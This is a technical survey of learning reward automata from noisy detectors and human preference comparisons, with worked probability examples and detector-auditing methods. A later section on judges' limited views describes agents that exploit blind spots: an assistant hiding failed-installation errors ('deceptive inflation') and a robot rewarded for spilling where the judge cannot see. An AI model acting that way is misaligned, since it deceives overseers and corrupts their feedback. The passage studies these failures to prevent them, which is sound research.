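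When all three relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the handwritten automaton. False reports of coffee and office can gradually move the handwritten automaton's belief to *done* and end the episode too early, whereas the learned automaton needed more evidence to reach *done*. This is useful for training an agent, but the automaton with the best returns can differ from the one that describes the task. Returns alone are therefore not enough for a designer who wants to know what a person prefers.

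In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated noise with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured the classifiers' accuracy by F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of events found and has a maximum of 1. Average scores ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail, with 0.94 for coffee and 0.72 for the office. Prob-IRM performed only slightly worse than the handwritten automaton, though neither reached optimal performance. Of the experiments, this one came closest to using a real detector, but the environment was still a grid.

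Long tasks were a bigger problem. At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall with four places and collapsed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free successful traces become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each event has a 0.8 chance of surviving the sampling, a sampled trace keeps all its events 51% of the time when there are three, but only 33% of the time when there are five. Noise also makes the solver slower. The solver took less than 1% of the running time on both coffee tasks, but an average of 27% and up to 75% when the agent had to visit A, B, C and D at a confidence of 0.8.

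The 2024 version covered only OfficeWorld and stored the agent's learned values in a table, so it had to round the beliefs. It also tested noisier detectors. With one noisy detector, agents still learned the coffee task when only half of its reports were right. With three, the experiments didn't finish within 24 hours at that accuracy, and Parać and colleagues put the practical lower limit at about 0.75.

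### Thresholds and rare outcomes

Thresholding is a simpler way to handle probabilities. It treats a proposition as true if its probability exceeds a fixed value. Parac and colleagues tested it on the coffee task with a confidence of 0.8 for every detector. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every report, so the learner could not find any automaton.

With detectors of this kind, every report of an event has the same probability, so a threshold accepts either all the reports or none. At 0.7, the learner treated the detectors' output as correct, as ISA does, yet it still performed well. This suggests that the penalties, which let ILASP ignore some examples, account for much of the performance on this task. An advantage of the belief over nodes is that it needs no threshold.

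However, penalties can also cause the learner to ignore real events. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent may visit either A or B. Each arrow adds 6 to the total the learner minimizes, and the penalties for ignoring visits add up to 10. The penalty for the rarer visit is therefore at most 5, so ignoring it always adds less to the total than a second arrow would. As the counts shift, the learner can keep switching forever between an automaton that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Endless switching is unlikely in practice, because each switch takes about 22% more episodes than the last, and the hundredth needs about 500 million new ones. The learner may still treat a rare event, such as a spill, as noise.

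Class weights reduce this problem for rare outcomes. Without them, the first automaton inferred for the coffee task only captured the need to avoid decorations, because an untrained agent breaks decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. Class weights cannot help if the environment hides an event's importance. For instance, if the agent can only reach the office after visiting the coffee machine, "office" alone predicts success, and the smallest automaton leaves coffee out.

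The belief update also assumes independent errors, so two more identical readings at the coffee machine raise the belief in *has coffee* from 0.65 to 0.96, even though they add no new information.

### Correcting the labels first

In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Christos Verginis and colleagues try to correct noisy labels instead of learning from them. Their method stores a probability for every proposition in every cell and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the agent gets a new reading of that cell.

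For example, a cell starts with a 2 in 108 chance of containing a coffee machine. One report from a 99% accurate detector raises this to 0.65, and a second raises it to 0.995. If the second reading is negative instead, the probability returns to 2 in 108 because the two readings cancel out.

The method then treats every proposition with a probability of at least 0.5 as true and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest automaton that fits the observed rewards. It keeps two sets of probabilities, one that produces the labels and one that it updates continuously. Once the two sets differ by more than a fixed amount (measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions), it adopts the newer set, discards the automaton and the stored traces, and starts again. Verginis and colleagues prove that this eventually yields an automaton equivalent to the true one,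 provided that episodes are long enough and the estimated labels eventually become more likely to be right than wrong. In their experiments, the method converged better than a version that never updated its probabilities.

This works well for a coffee machine that stays in one place. Parać and colleagues object that it cannot be used if the layout changes between episodes, and the 2026 paper adds that it would require dividing continuous environments into cells. It would not suit spills either, because a spill happens during a trajectory and is not a property of a cell.

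A designer who learns the automaton from comparisons would not need to discard the data at each restart. The judges watched the videos, so their answers remain valid when the labels change. The designer can recompute the label traces of all the recordings and fit a new automaton to the old answers.

### Without known outcomes

Prob-IRM's examples require certainty about whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if a supervisor, such as a person, can accurately judge whether the task is complete. Verginis and colleagues likewise assume that the agent observes its rewards.

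A person's preference for trajectory A over trajectory B doesn't establish whether either one succeeded. Both may have succeeded or both may have failed, and the person may have chosen by mistake. The learner therefore cannot sort the sampled traces into successes and failures, so it cannot calculate the class weights or the error that triggers relearning.

The Bradley-Terry model offers a replacement. Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) be its logistic function. If we knew the true label traces ℓ and ℓ′ of the two trajectories, an automaton would give them scores G(ℓ) and G(ℓ′), and the probability that the person prefers A would be

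σ((G(ℓ) − G(ℓ′)) / β)

We only know how probable each trace is, given what the detectors reported. Call these probabilities Q_A(ℓ) and Q_B(ℓ′). If the detector errors in the two trajectories are independent, the law of total probability gives

P(A ≻ B) = Σ_ℓ Σ_ℓ′ Q_A(ℓ) · Q_B(ℓ′) · σ((G(ℓ) − G(ℓ′)) / β)

This is a derivation, and it seems no one has published a test of it. The derivation assumes that the judge saw what really happened and that only the events in the labels affect the answer. For a judge who goes by the final node, it reduces to the average over pairs of final nodes described earlier for gradient descent.

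The closest published work appears to be *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), which computes each trajectory's score from beliefs about the environment's state and puts the difference between scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore accounts for uncertainty before applying the logistic function σ. This suits a judge who is as uncertain as the learner, but not one who saw what happened, such as the coffee being delivered.

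### A certain success against a probable one

Suppose trajectory A is certain to have delivered coffee, and B delivered it with a probability of 0.65. A delivery is worth 1 and anything else 0. The person is fairly consistent, with β = 0.2, so the logistic function has a slope factor of 1/β = 5. There are three ways to predict how often people will prefer A:

- Averaging over what may have happened gives 0.65 · σ(0) + 0.35 · σ(5) = 0.65 · 0.5 + 0.35 · 0.993 ≈ 0.67.
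- Plugging in the expected reward gives B a score of 0.65, so the prediction is σ(5 · 0.35) ≈ 0.85.
- Thresholding at 0.5 counts B as a delivery, so the prediction is σ(0) = 0.50.

If the 0.65 is accurate, people who watch many such pairs will choose A about 67% of the time, because they are indifferent when B delivered the coffee and almost always choose A when B didn't. Expected reward is the right quantity for an agent that must act under uncertainty, as in Prob-IRM, but not for predicting what a well-informed judge will choose.

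How much this matters depends on how consistent people are:

| Slope factor | Averaging | Expected reward | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Very large | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For erratic judges, the expected reward is a good approximation and easier to compute. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that the logistic function is steepest when the two scores are equal and flattens as they move apart. The function is nearly straight over small score differences, so averaging before or after applying it gives nearly the same result.

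The wrong prediction also leads to the wrong reward. To match people who choose A 67% of the time, a learner that uses expected rewards would have to set the reward for a delivery to 0.41 instead of 1. A learner that uses thresholding would predict 50% whatever the reward, so it could not learn the reward from these comparisons.

Averaging removes this bias only if the probabilities are right. In trajectories that resemble good deliveries, about 96% of the coffee reports are correct, not 65%. People would then choose A only 52% of the time. To fit this rate, a learner that still used 0.65 would assign a delivery a value of about 0.05. The designer should therefore estimate how common an event is in the kind of trajectory the judges compare, for example from a sample of hand-labelled videos.

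### What the answers reveal about the labels

The same formula lets a comparison correct a label. Before anyone compares A with B, the probability that B delivered coffee is 0.65. If the person prefers A, Bayes' rule lowers it to

0.65 · 0.5 / 0.67 ≈ 0.48

and if the person prefers B, it rises to 0.99. These updates use the current automaton and its rewards, so a learner would have to alternate between updating the labels and refitting the automaton. If the automaton is badly wrong, the updates can make correct labels worse.

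Several answers about the same pair need some care. If three people prefer A, it is tempting to multiply their probabilities and get 0.67³ ≈ 0.30. But all three watched the same video, in which B either delivered the coffee or did not. The learner must multiply within each case and average afterwards:

0.65 · 0.5³ + 0.35 · 0.993³ ≈ 0.42

The probability that B delivered coffee then falls to 0.19. The same applies when one trajectory appears in several pairs, because its true labels don't change.

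### Fitting an automaton to averaged preferences

To choose between automata, a learner could minimise

λ · (size of the automaton) − Σ ln P(answer)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and λ sets the price of a larger automaton. The first term does the job of ILASP's rule length, and the second replaces the penalties for wrong outcomes.

Long trajectories have too many possible label traces to list. For final-node judgements, the learner can compute P exactly from the belief over nodes. For summed rewards, it could keep a joint belief over the node and the total so far, or sample traces as Prob-IRM does. Ten samples per trajectory would give a rough estimate, because an event with a probability of 0.65 would typically appear in about five to eight of them, and this error would directly affect the predicted preference.

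To keep using a solver like ILASP, a designer could turn each answer into weighted examples. For our pair, ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ would be preferred to ⟨{office}⟩ in 35% of the sampled trace pairs. In the other 65%, both traces would have the same labels, so the designer could leave those pairs out. The answer would still be some evidence that coffee matters. If both coffee reports had a probability of 0.65, equally many samples would support each direction, and the answer would rightly have no net effect.

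The test for relearning needs a new threshold as well. Prob-IRM's error would become −ln P(answer), but even the correct automaton cannot predict every choice. For pairs like ours, its average error would be

−0.67 · ln 0.67 − 0.33 · ln 0.33 ≈ 0.63

which is above Prob-IRM's threshold of 0.6, so the learner would keep trying to replace a correct automaton. It should instead compare the average error with the error that the automaton itself predicts, and relearn only if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

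## Events that the sensors or the human judge cannot see

The probabilities in the previous section describe a detector that sometimes misclassifies what it observes, but some events leave no trace in the current observation. A camera facing a closed cupboard records the same image whether or not there is coffee inside, so even a perfect image classifier can only estimate how often the cupboard is stocked. The person who compares the videos also cannot see some events, and these may differ from the ones the robot's sensors miss.

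### Looking again at a closed door

Suppose a robot has to restock the office's coffee cupboard unless someone has already done so. The proposition "stocked" moves the automaton from *start* to *stocked*, and on 65% of mornings the cupboard is already full. The robot waits in front of the closed door for ten steps. As with the repeated readings at the coffee machine, the belief update treats the ten looks as independent, so the belief in *stocked* rises to

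1 − 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.99997

although the robot has learned nothing since the first image. The right belief is still 0.65, because the cupboard was either stocked at all ten steps or at none of them.

Looking again can help when a detector is noisy, since a sharp frame may follow a blurred one. To tell a noisy detector from an event the sensors cannot see, a designer can ask whether a careful person could identify the event from the robot's observation alone. If so, a better detector will help. Otherwise, the robot has to remember earlier observations, act to reveal the event (by opening a door, for example) or get another sensor.

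The update also fails if the robot later opens the cupboard and finds it empty. The belief in *stocked* should then fall to 0, but it cannot fall at all because the automaton has no arrow from *stocked* back to *start*. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that independent updates can give the wrong belief even with the best possible step-by-step detector.

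### Tracking the node of a known automaton

The 2024 paper extends Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*. In both, the designer supplies the automaton and the agent receives the true rewards during training, so the experiments test how well an agent can follow an automaton, not whether it can learn one. They compare four methods:

- *Thresholding* (called Naive in 2024) picks the most likely label at each step and keeps a single node.
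- *Independent updating* is the belief update that fails at the closed cupboard.
- *A recurrent policy* ignores the automaton and chooses actions with a recurrent network.
- *Node prediction* estimates the probability of each node directly from the whole history. The 2022 version trains a recurrent network on histories whose true nodes are known, minimising −ln of the probability it gives to the true node. The 2024 paper calls the general method Temporal Dependency Modelling.

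Four domains from 2024 involve events that an agent can't observe with certainty. In Gold Mining, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it knows only a probability that each cell contains gold. One cell with a probability of 0.6 actually contains worthless pyrite. In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and then returns home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure that three chores are done. Each is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't check from outside the room. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of the colour it is told and then enter a portal.

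| Domain | Thresholding | Independent updating | Node prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs in the same cell again and again | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

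Kitchen has the same structure as the cupboard. After ten steps outside, independent updating gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98 of having been done, and all three together about 0.95. The correct figures are 0.33 and 0.04. The robot therefore expects to be rewarded for leaving a kitchen it never entered. Thresholding succeeds in Kitchen only because each chore is more likely to be undone. If each chore were already done 60% of the time, a robot using thresholding would assume before entering that all three were done.

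In every domain except Gold Mining, the researchers trained the detectors and the node predictor on the same 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true events and nodes. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training both alongside the agent to show that the difficulty does not come from a lack of data. In every domain, the agent using node prediction did about as well as one given the true labels, while the recurrent policy made little progress. Node prediction also gave the most accurate beliefs on recorded test trajectories.

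Methods sometimes earned good returns despite inaccurate beliefs about the current node. In Colour Matching, the step-by-step methods tracked the node poorly on random trajectories, probably because many of these stayed near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. A trained agent could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar. A learner that works from recorded comparisons can't change the trajectories, so results on test trajectories are a better guide than returns to how well it would do.

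In 2022, Li and colleagues also varied the size of the errors in a mining task. Thresholding was unaffected by small errors but failed as soon as one cell fell on the wrong side of 0.5. Independent updating did badly overall, for the same reason as in Gold Mining. A version that counted each cell only once was much more robust, but it needs a finite list of cells, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

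The 2024 paper also tested GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, without training it on the task. It was nearly as useful to the step-by-step methods as a detector trained on true labels. A stronger model might read the light more reliably, but it still couldn't see the light when the agent reverses.

### Hidden events when the automaton is unknown

A node predictor must be trained on histories whose nodes are known. Someone inferring the automaton from comparisons doesn't have such histories, and every candidate automaton would need its own predictor. Li and colleagues add that some arrows may occur too rarely for a predictor to learn them.

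A learner can instead predict whole label traces, which don't depend on the automaton. The averaged preference formula in the previous section uses the probability Q(ℓ) of a complete trace ℓ and doesn't require the steps to be independent. For the closed cupboard, Q is 0.65 for the trace where "stocked" is true at every step and 0.35 for the trace where it is never true. The learner can then run every candidate automaton on both traces.

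Prob-IRM samples each step separately, which would work badly here. Over ten steps, the cupboard would stay in one condition in only 1.3% of its samples. In the rest, coffee would appear or disappear behind a closed door. Nearly every sample would reach *stocked*. Drawing the hidden fact once per sample and keeping it until something could have changed it would fix this. That is easy for a cupboard but much harder for events that influence each other because, according to the 2022 paper, a complete model may need the joint distribution of all the propositions at all steps.

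Unlike live sensors, recordings let the learner use later observations to correct earlier labels. If the robot opens the cupboard at step 11, the learner can correct the labels of the first ten steps. The robot had to choose its first ten actions without this information, so a label that is good enough for learning the automaton may come too late to guide the robot's actions.

### Automata that predict observations

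One can also define events only by what the agent observes and use the automaton's nodes to store the rest. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) does this in a grid with three rooms and a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating a cookie.

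An automaton with one node reproduces these rewards perfectly, because "cookie eaten" is an event. However, it doesn't help the agent find the cookie. The researchers therefore look for an automaton that narrows down what the agent can observe next. Let N(u, l) be the set of labels that followed label l in the recordings while the automaton was in node u. The method minimises

Σ ln |N(u, l)|

over all steps of all recordings, with a limit on the number of nodes. Suppose the agent is in the hallway. With one node, six labels can follow: hallway, yellow room, and the red or blue room with or without a cookie. If the node records that the cookie is in the red room, only four can follow, because the red room can't be empty and the blue room must be. This lowers the cost of the step from ln 6 ≈ 1.79 to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The best automaton has four nodes: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie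 in the red room and cookie in the blue room.

A local search changes one arrow at a time and avoids automata it has already visited. In three grid domains, agents with the learned automata clearly outperformed agents with recurrent networks, even though the recurrent agents also received the labels. The agents with learned automata came close to the best possible behaviour in the cookie domain and one other.

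Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also requires the designer to supply the detectors, which take the agent's last action and the observations before and after it. The method treats the detectors' output as correct, and they leave noisy detectors as an open problem. The search can also miss an important event. In their example, a button switches off a force that drags the agent downwards. Pressing it changes how likely each move is to succeed but not which labels can follow, so remembering the press does not lower the value that the search minimizes.

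The method could fail to record a spill for the same reason. If the spill rules out no later label, remembering it does not improve the prediction, even if people mind the spill a lot. In the other direction, when people judge only by cookies eaten, fitting their comparisons does not require the four-node automaton that the agent needs to find the cookies. A designer may therefore want to run two automata together, one fitted to the comparisons to supply the reward and one fitted to the observations to supply the memory.

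### Spills that only the judge sees

Learning from comparisons involves up to three views of the same trajectory. The judge watches a video, the detectors use sensor readings, and the agent may act on a different input, such as the robot's own camera.

Suppose the judge's video shows the cup, but the robot records only its position and speed. A clean delivery and a spilled one can then have the same label trace, and the same-label test will reveal that something is missing. The learner may still appear to make progress if a recorded event happens to go with spills. Say that 60% of fast deliveries spill and 10% of slow ones do, and that people subtract 2 from their score for a spill. If scores are linear and people don't care about speed itself, the learner finds a penalty for driving fast of

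2 · (0.6 − 0.1) = 1

An agent trained on this penalty drives slowly and spills less, so the training appears to have worked. If someone then puts a lid on the cup, the agent still drives slowly, even though it no longer needs to. More comparisons would make the estimate of the penalty of 1 more precise, but they would not turn it into a penalty for spills.

The easiest repair is often to run a detector on the video that the judge watched, since the recording already exists. The automaton can then have an event for spills, but the robot may still be unable to sense them in use. Li and colleagues give an extreme example of the harm this can do. A hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step for choosing the matching action. An agent that sees the true labels can choose correctly at every step after the first, but one that doesn't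 can only guess and is right half the time. Similarly, a robot that can't sense spills can learn to drive carefully, but it can't decide to go back for a fresh cup after spilling one. To do that, it needs its own sensor, such as a scale under the cup.

### Spills that the judge misses

If the robot has the scale but is filmed from behind, the judge can't see the cup. The detector registers every spill, but the judge rates a spilled delivery and a clean one as equally good, so the learned reward has no penalty for spills. The judge's answers don't contradict each other, and they match those of a person who doesn't mind spills. The same-label test doesn't help because the two deliveries have different labels.

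Something similar has happened with real people. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

If judges notice only some spills, the learner underestimates the penalty. Suppose the true penalty for a spill is 2 and β = 1, so people who notice the spill choose the clean delivery 88% of the time. If they notice half of the spills and otherwise assume that both deliveries were clean, they choose the clean one 69% of the time overall. The learner then infers a penalty of 0.8.

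If the labels don't record where the judge could see, the shrunken penalty applies to all spills. But if there is also a proposition "behind the counter", and the counter blocks the judge's view, the learner can fit the judge's answers better by giving spills behind the counter no penalty. An agent trained on this automaton would rush there and be careful everywhere else. An extra event usually makes the labels more adequate, but here it lets the automaton reproduce the judge's blind spot.

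Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general problem. Their agent sees the full state, while the judge sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. They show that a learner that ignores this difference ends up rewarding how good a trajectory looks to the judge. The resulting behaviour can go wrong in two ways:

- In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than a reference agent partly because the judge overestimates it more. In their example, a software assistant hides the error messages of a failed installation.
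- In *overjustification*, the agent reduces the judge's underestimation of it, but at a cost that makes its behaviour worse than the reference. Their assistant prints long logs, which the user dislikes, to prove that an installation worked. A coffee robot might keep stopping to show the camera a full cup until the coffee is cold.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur if what happened fully determines what the judge observes, the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best to the judge.

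### Allowing for what the judge believed

A learner that knows the judge's beliefs can do better. The judge's expected score for a trajectory is the average of G over everything the judge thinks may have happened. Lang and colleagues put the difference between the two trajectories' expected scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. The averaging belongs inside the logistic function here because the judge is uncertain about what happened. In the previous section, the judge knew what had happened and the learner didn't, so the right method was to average the predicted preferences.

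Even then, some questions may have no answer. Suppose that after seeing a delivery from behind, the judge thinks that it was clean with probability 0.7 and spilled with probability 0.3. Let a clean delivery be worth a and a spilled one b, compared with 0 for no delivery. With β known, unlimited comparisons with trajectories without a delivery determine only the average

0.7a + 0.3b

If this is 0.7, the values a = 1 and b = 0 fit, as do 0.7 and 0.7. So do 0.4 and 1.4, which describe a person who prefers spills. In general, if G is the true score, the scores that fit the comparisons are those of the form

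G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ can be any score that comes from a reward function and averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of these G′ the *ambiguity*.

A second camera angle can remove this ambiguity. Suppose floor reflections in some videos make the judge think the delivery was clean with probability 0.2 and spilled with probability 0.8. Comparisons with these videos give a second equation, 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2, and the only solution to both equations is a = 1 and b = 0. The two views differ enough to determine both values, even though neither view is clear. For beliefs about features, such as "delivered" and "spilled", Lang and Forré state that it is enough for the true features of every trajectory to be weighted sums of the judge's beliefs about the available observations.

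The learner also has to know the judge's beliefs at least roughly. If the judge's probability of a clean delivery in the second view was 0.3, a learner that assumed 0.2 would get a = 0.94 and b = 0.14, which is close to the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. However, their bound gets worse as the views become more alike. If the learner assumes 0.65 for the second view and the true probability is 0.75, the same error of 0.1 gives a = 0.4 and b = 1.4.

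They tested the idea on two settings of each software example, using a simulated judge whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. A learner that ignored the judge's limited view failed in all four cases, while one that accounted for it found the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. The problems are tiny, and real judges don't hold exact probabilities over everything that may have happened. Lang and Forré suggest using large pre-trained models to represent what judges believe, but their paper is purely theoretical.

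A more direct option for a reward automaton is to ask the judge, after each comparison, which events happened in each video. The learner would fit the automaton to the label traces that the judge described, then use the sensors' labels to reward the agent. A judge who approves of a spilled delivery, believing it was clean, would then provide correct evidence about clean deliveries. This follows Lang and Forré's proposal to credit feedback to the behaviour that the judge believed happened, but it would still need testing. The learner also couldn't find out how bad spills are if the judges never see one.

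### What more comparisons can repair

More comparisons average out random variation in the answers. They can also resolve ambiguity if the new videos show the events from different views and the learner has a rough model of what judges believe after watching each one. Repeating the same views makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct the wrong ones.

| Situation | Effect of more comparisons from the same views | Repair |
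|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the spill, no sensor records it | Strengthen the evidence that an event is missing | New sensor, or a detector that reads the judge's video |
| Sensor records the spill, judge never sees it | Confirm a false penalty of zero | Better view for the judge |
| Judge notices some spills | Make a penalty that is too small more precise | Better view, or a measured rate of noticing |
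| Neither sees the spill | None | New sensor and a better view |
| Judge and detector see it, agent cannot | Improve the reward, but not what the agent can sense | Sensor on the robot, or actions that reveal the event |

Not every comparison needs a better view. Lang and colleagues mention mixing cheap judgements from partial views with expensive ones from full views. Since the detector identifies which deliveries spilled, its output can be used to choose which comparisons get the expensive judgements. For a spill with a penalty of 2, about 18 of 20 answers from a close-up of the cup would favour the clean delivery. If the judges were indifferent, 15 or more answers would favour it only about 2% of the time. Answers from the view from behind would split about 10 to 10, and thousands more would not change that.

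## Checking a learned reward automaton and locating its faults

Before training an agent on a learned automaton, a designer has to decide whether to trust it. The usual test is to hold back some of the preference comparisons and check how many the automaton predicts correctly. High accuracy is not enough to accept the automaton, although low accuracy is a good reason to reject it.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

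In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural reward models on about 52,000 simulated comparisons and then trained agents on the learned rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
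| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most recorded trajectories of the feeding task, the robot approached the mouth from the front. A reward for reducing the signed distance to the mouth therefore predicted the comparisons well, but it also encouraged the trained robot to move the spoon behind the person's head. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories, so testing on them could not reveal the mistake.

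A wrong grounding can go unnoticed in the same way. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A model that labels both as "red light" always stops correctly. If a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the same model may drive into a pedestrian.

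Two detectors that give the same labels on every recorded trajectory have the same accuracy on any comparisons drawn from those recordings. Accuracy can also be a poor way to choose between models. On two of Bewley and colleagues' three aircraft tasks, reward trees matched more of the simulated judge's answers than neural networks did, but the agents trained on the trees did not perform better.

### Auditing each event

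The designer should start with the detectors, because every later check depends on the labels they produce. For each event, a reviewer should take separate samples of moments when the detector fired and moments when it didn't, and decide whether the event happened at each one. The first sample shows the detector's false alarms, and the second shows its misses.

Suppose there are 1,000 recorded trajectories of 100 steps each, and the spill detector reported a spill once in each of 200 trajectories. A random sample of 300 steps would contain fewer than one of these reports on average, too few to estimate false alarms, but checking all 200 reports is easy.

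That leaves 99,800 silent moments. The reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no missed spill. If a share p of the silent moments were misses, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.01. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that misses make up at most about 1% of the silent moments. (With no errors in n checks, the limit is roughly 3/n.)

But 1% of the 99,800 silent moments is almost 1,000 missed spills. Even if all 200 reports are right, the detector may be finding only 200 of about 1,200 spills, a sensitivity of 17%. To show that it missed no more than 20, the reviewer would have to check about 14,000 silent moments without finding an error.

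The reviewer can reduce this work in two ways. If spills can happen only while the robot is holding a cup, the reviewer can check only the silent moments when it was holding one. If there are 10,000 of these, 300 clean checks limit the misses to about 100. The reviewer can also watch whole videos. If the reviewer watches 300 of the 800 trajectories without a report and finds no spill, then at most six of the 800 contain one, again with 95% confidence. Those 300 videos cover 30,000 moments, but people watch video much faster than they label separate frames.

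Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed a more efficient audit for wildlife records from Kenya in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. They group the records by reported label and camera, and count how often records with each reported label turn out to have each true label. They then review more records from large groups whose labels are uncertain. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, theirs remain valid if the auditor checks them after every review and stops as soon as they are narrow enough. For 33,403 records, the method typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows early stopping.

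Two points is far too loose for a spill that the detector reports in 0.2% of steps. However, Lin and colleagues also weight errors by their consequences, which is useful here. In the Kenyan data, wrong labels raised a biodiversity score from 4.94 to 8.16. Mistaking cattle for a lion can add a rare species, whereas confusing two common species may hardly matter. Likewise, a false "coffee" label in the coffee automaton matters only if the robot has no coffee yet. Reviewers should therefore prioritize detections that move the automaton to a different node.

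Software that searches for suspicious labels can't replace these reviews. It usually compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 document labels, points out that this works only when errors are rare, because the model learns errors that are frequent and follow a pattern. For example, if a coffee detector regularly fires at tea machines, a model trained on its output will learn to make the same mistake.

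### Learning again from corrected labels

The audit measures how often the detectors are wrong, but not whether their errors changed the automaton. To find out, the designer can correct the labels of a small set of trajectories by hand, say 50, and run the learner twice on the comparisons among them, first with the detectors' labels and then with the corrected ones. The first run is necessary because with only 50 trajectories, the learner may produce a different automaton from the original even when the labels are the same. A learner that starts from random values needs several runs with each set of labels.

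If only the labels differ between the runs, any consistent change in the automaton comes from detector errors. For example, adding coffee pickups that the detector missed might remove an arrow from *start* to *done* at the office. If both automata are the same and predict badly, the cause is more likely to be a missing event, inconsistent answers or the learner. If both predict well, the detector errors probably did little harm in these 50 trajectories.

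### Comparing behaviour and structure

Two automata can look different and still rank every trajectory the same way. Suppose one has a single *has coffee* node, and another has a separate node for each of two coffee machines. If both of these nodes have the same value and lead to *done* at the office, the additional node makes no difference to the ranking. Hsiung and colleagues call two automata order-respecting equivalent if, for every two sequences, they agree on which is better or that the two are equal. (Their own experiments used the stricter test of equal values.)

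For final-node judgements, a designer can check this exactly in a small environment. In their proof about the length of histories, Shehab and colleagues run two automata in parallel, each with its own labelling function. The same construction gives a list of all the pairs (u, v) such that some trajectory leads the first automaton to u and the second to v. Let f and g be the values of their nodes. The two automata rank all trajectories identically if, for every two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′) on the list,

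f(u) > f(u′) exactly when g(v) > g(v′)

Automata with three and four nodes have at most 12 such pairs. With camera images, the designer can instead run both automata on the recordings, but this covers only the pairs that occur in them.

If the rankings differ, the agreement measured on random sequences depends on how one generates them, as Clun, Shin and colleagues (2022) show in *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*. They instead count all sequences up to a chosen length, and find that accuracy can also vary with that length.

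The coffee task shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the only labels are c for coffee and o for office, and a faulty automaton rewards any visit to the office. Of the 2ⁿ sequences of length n, the faulty automaton accepts 2ⁿ − 1 and the correct one accepts 2ⁿ − n − 1. At length 2, only a third of the sequences that the faulty automaton accepts are real deliveries. The share rises to 84% at length 5 and 99% at length 10, because a long random sequence almost always contains an office visit after a coffee. But an agent trained on the faulty automaton will go straight to the office without coffee, and the two automata disagree about that behavior. A designer should therefore look at the shortest disagreements and not rely on a percentage.

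Comparing the structure helps to locate a difference. *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems* (2022) describes *LTSDiff*, an algorithm that scores the similarity of every pair of nodes and then builds a compact diagram of the differences. For the faulty coffee automaton, such a diagram would show that *has coffee* is missing and that the office leads directly from *start* to *done*.

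### Showing people the moments behind each arrow

Most people would probably struggle to judge an automaton from a diagram. In *STL* (2023), 62 adults decided whether a temporal-logic specification would always lead to a winning plan in a game of capture the flag. They were right only 45% of the time, although the question was yes-or-no. No published study seems to have tested whether people can find faults in a reward automaton. It would be unwise to assume that a four-node diagram is easier to understand than a logical formula, though it may be.

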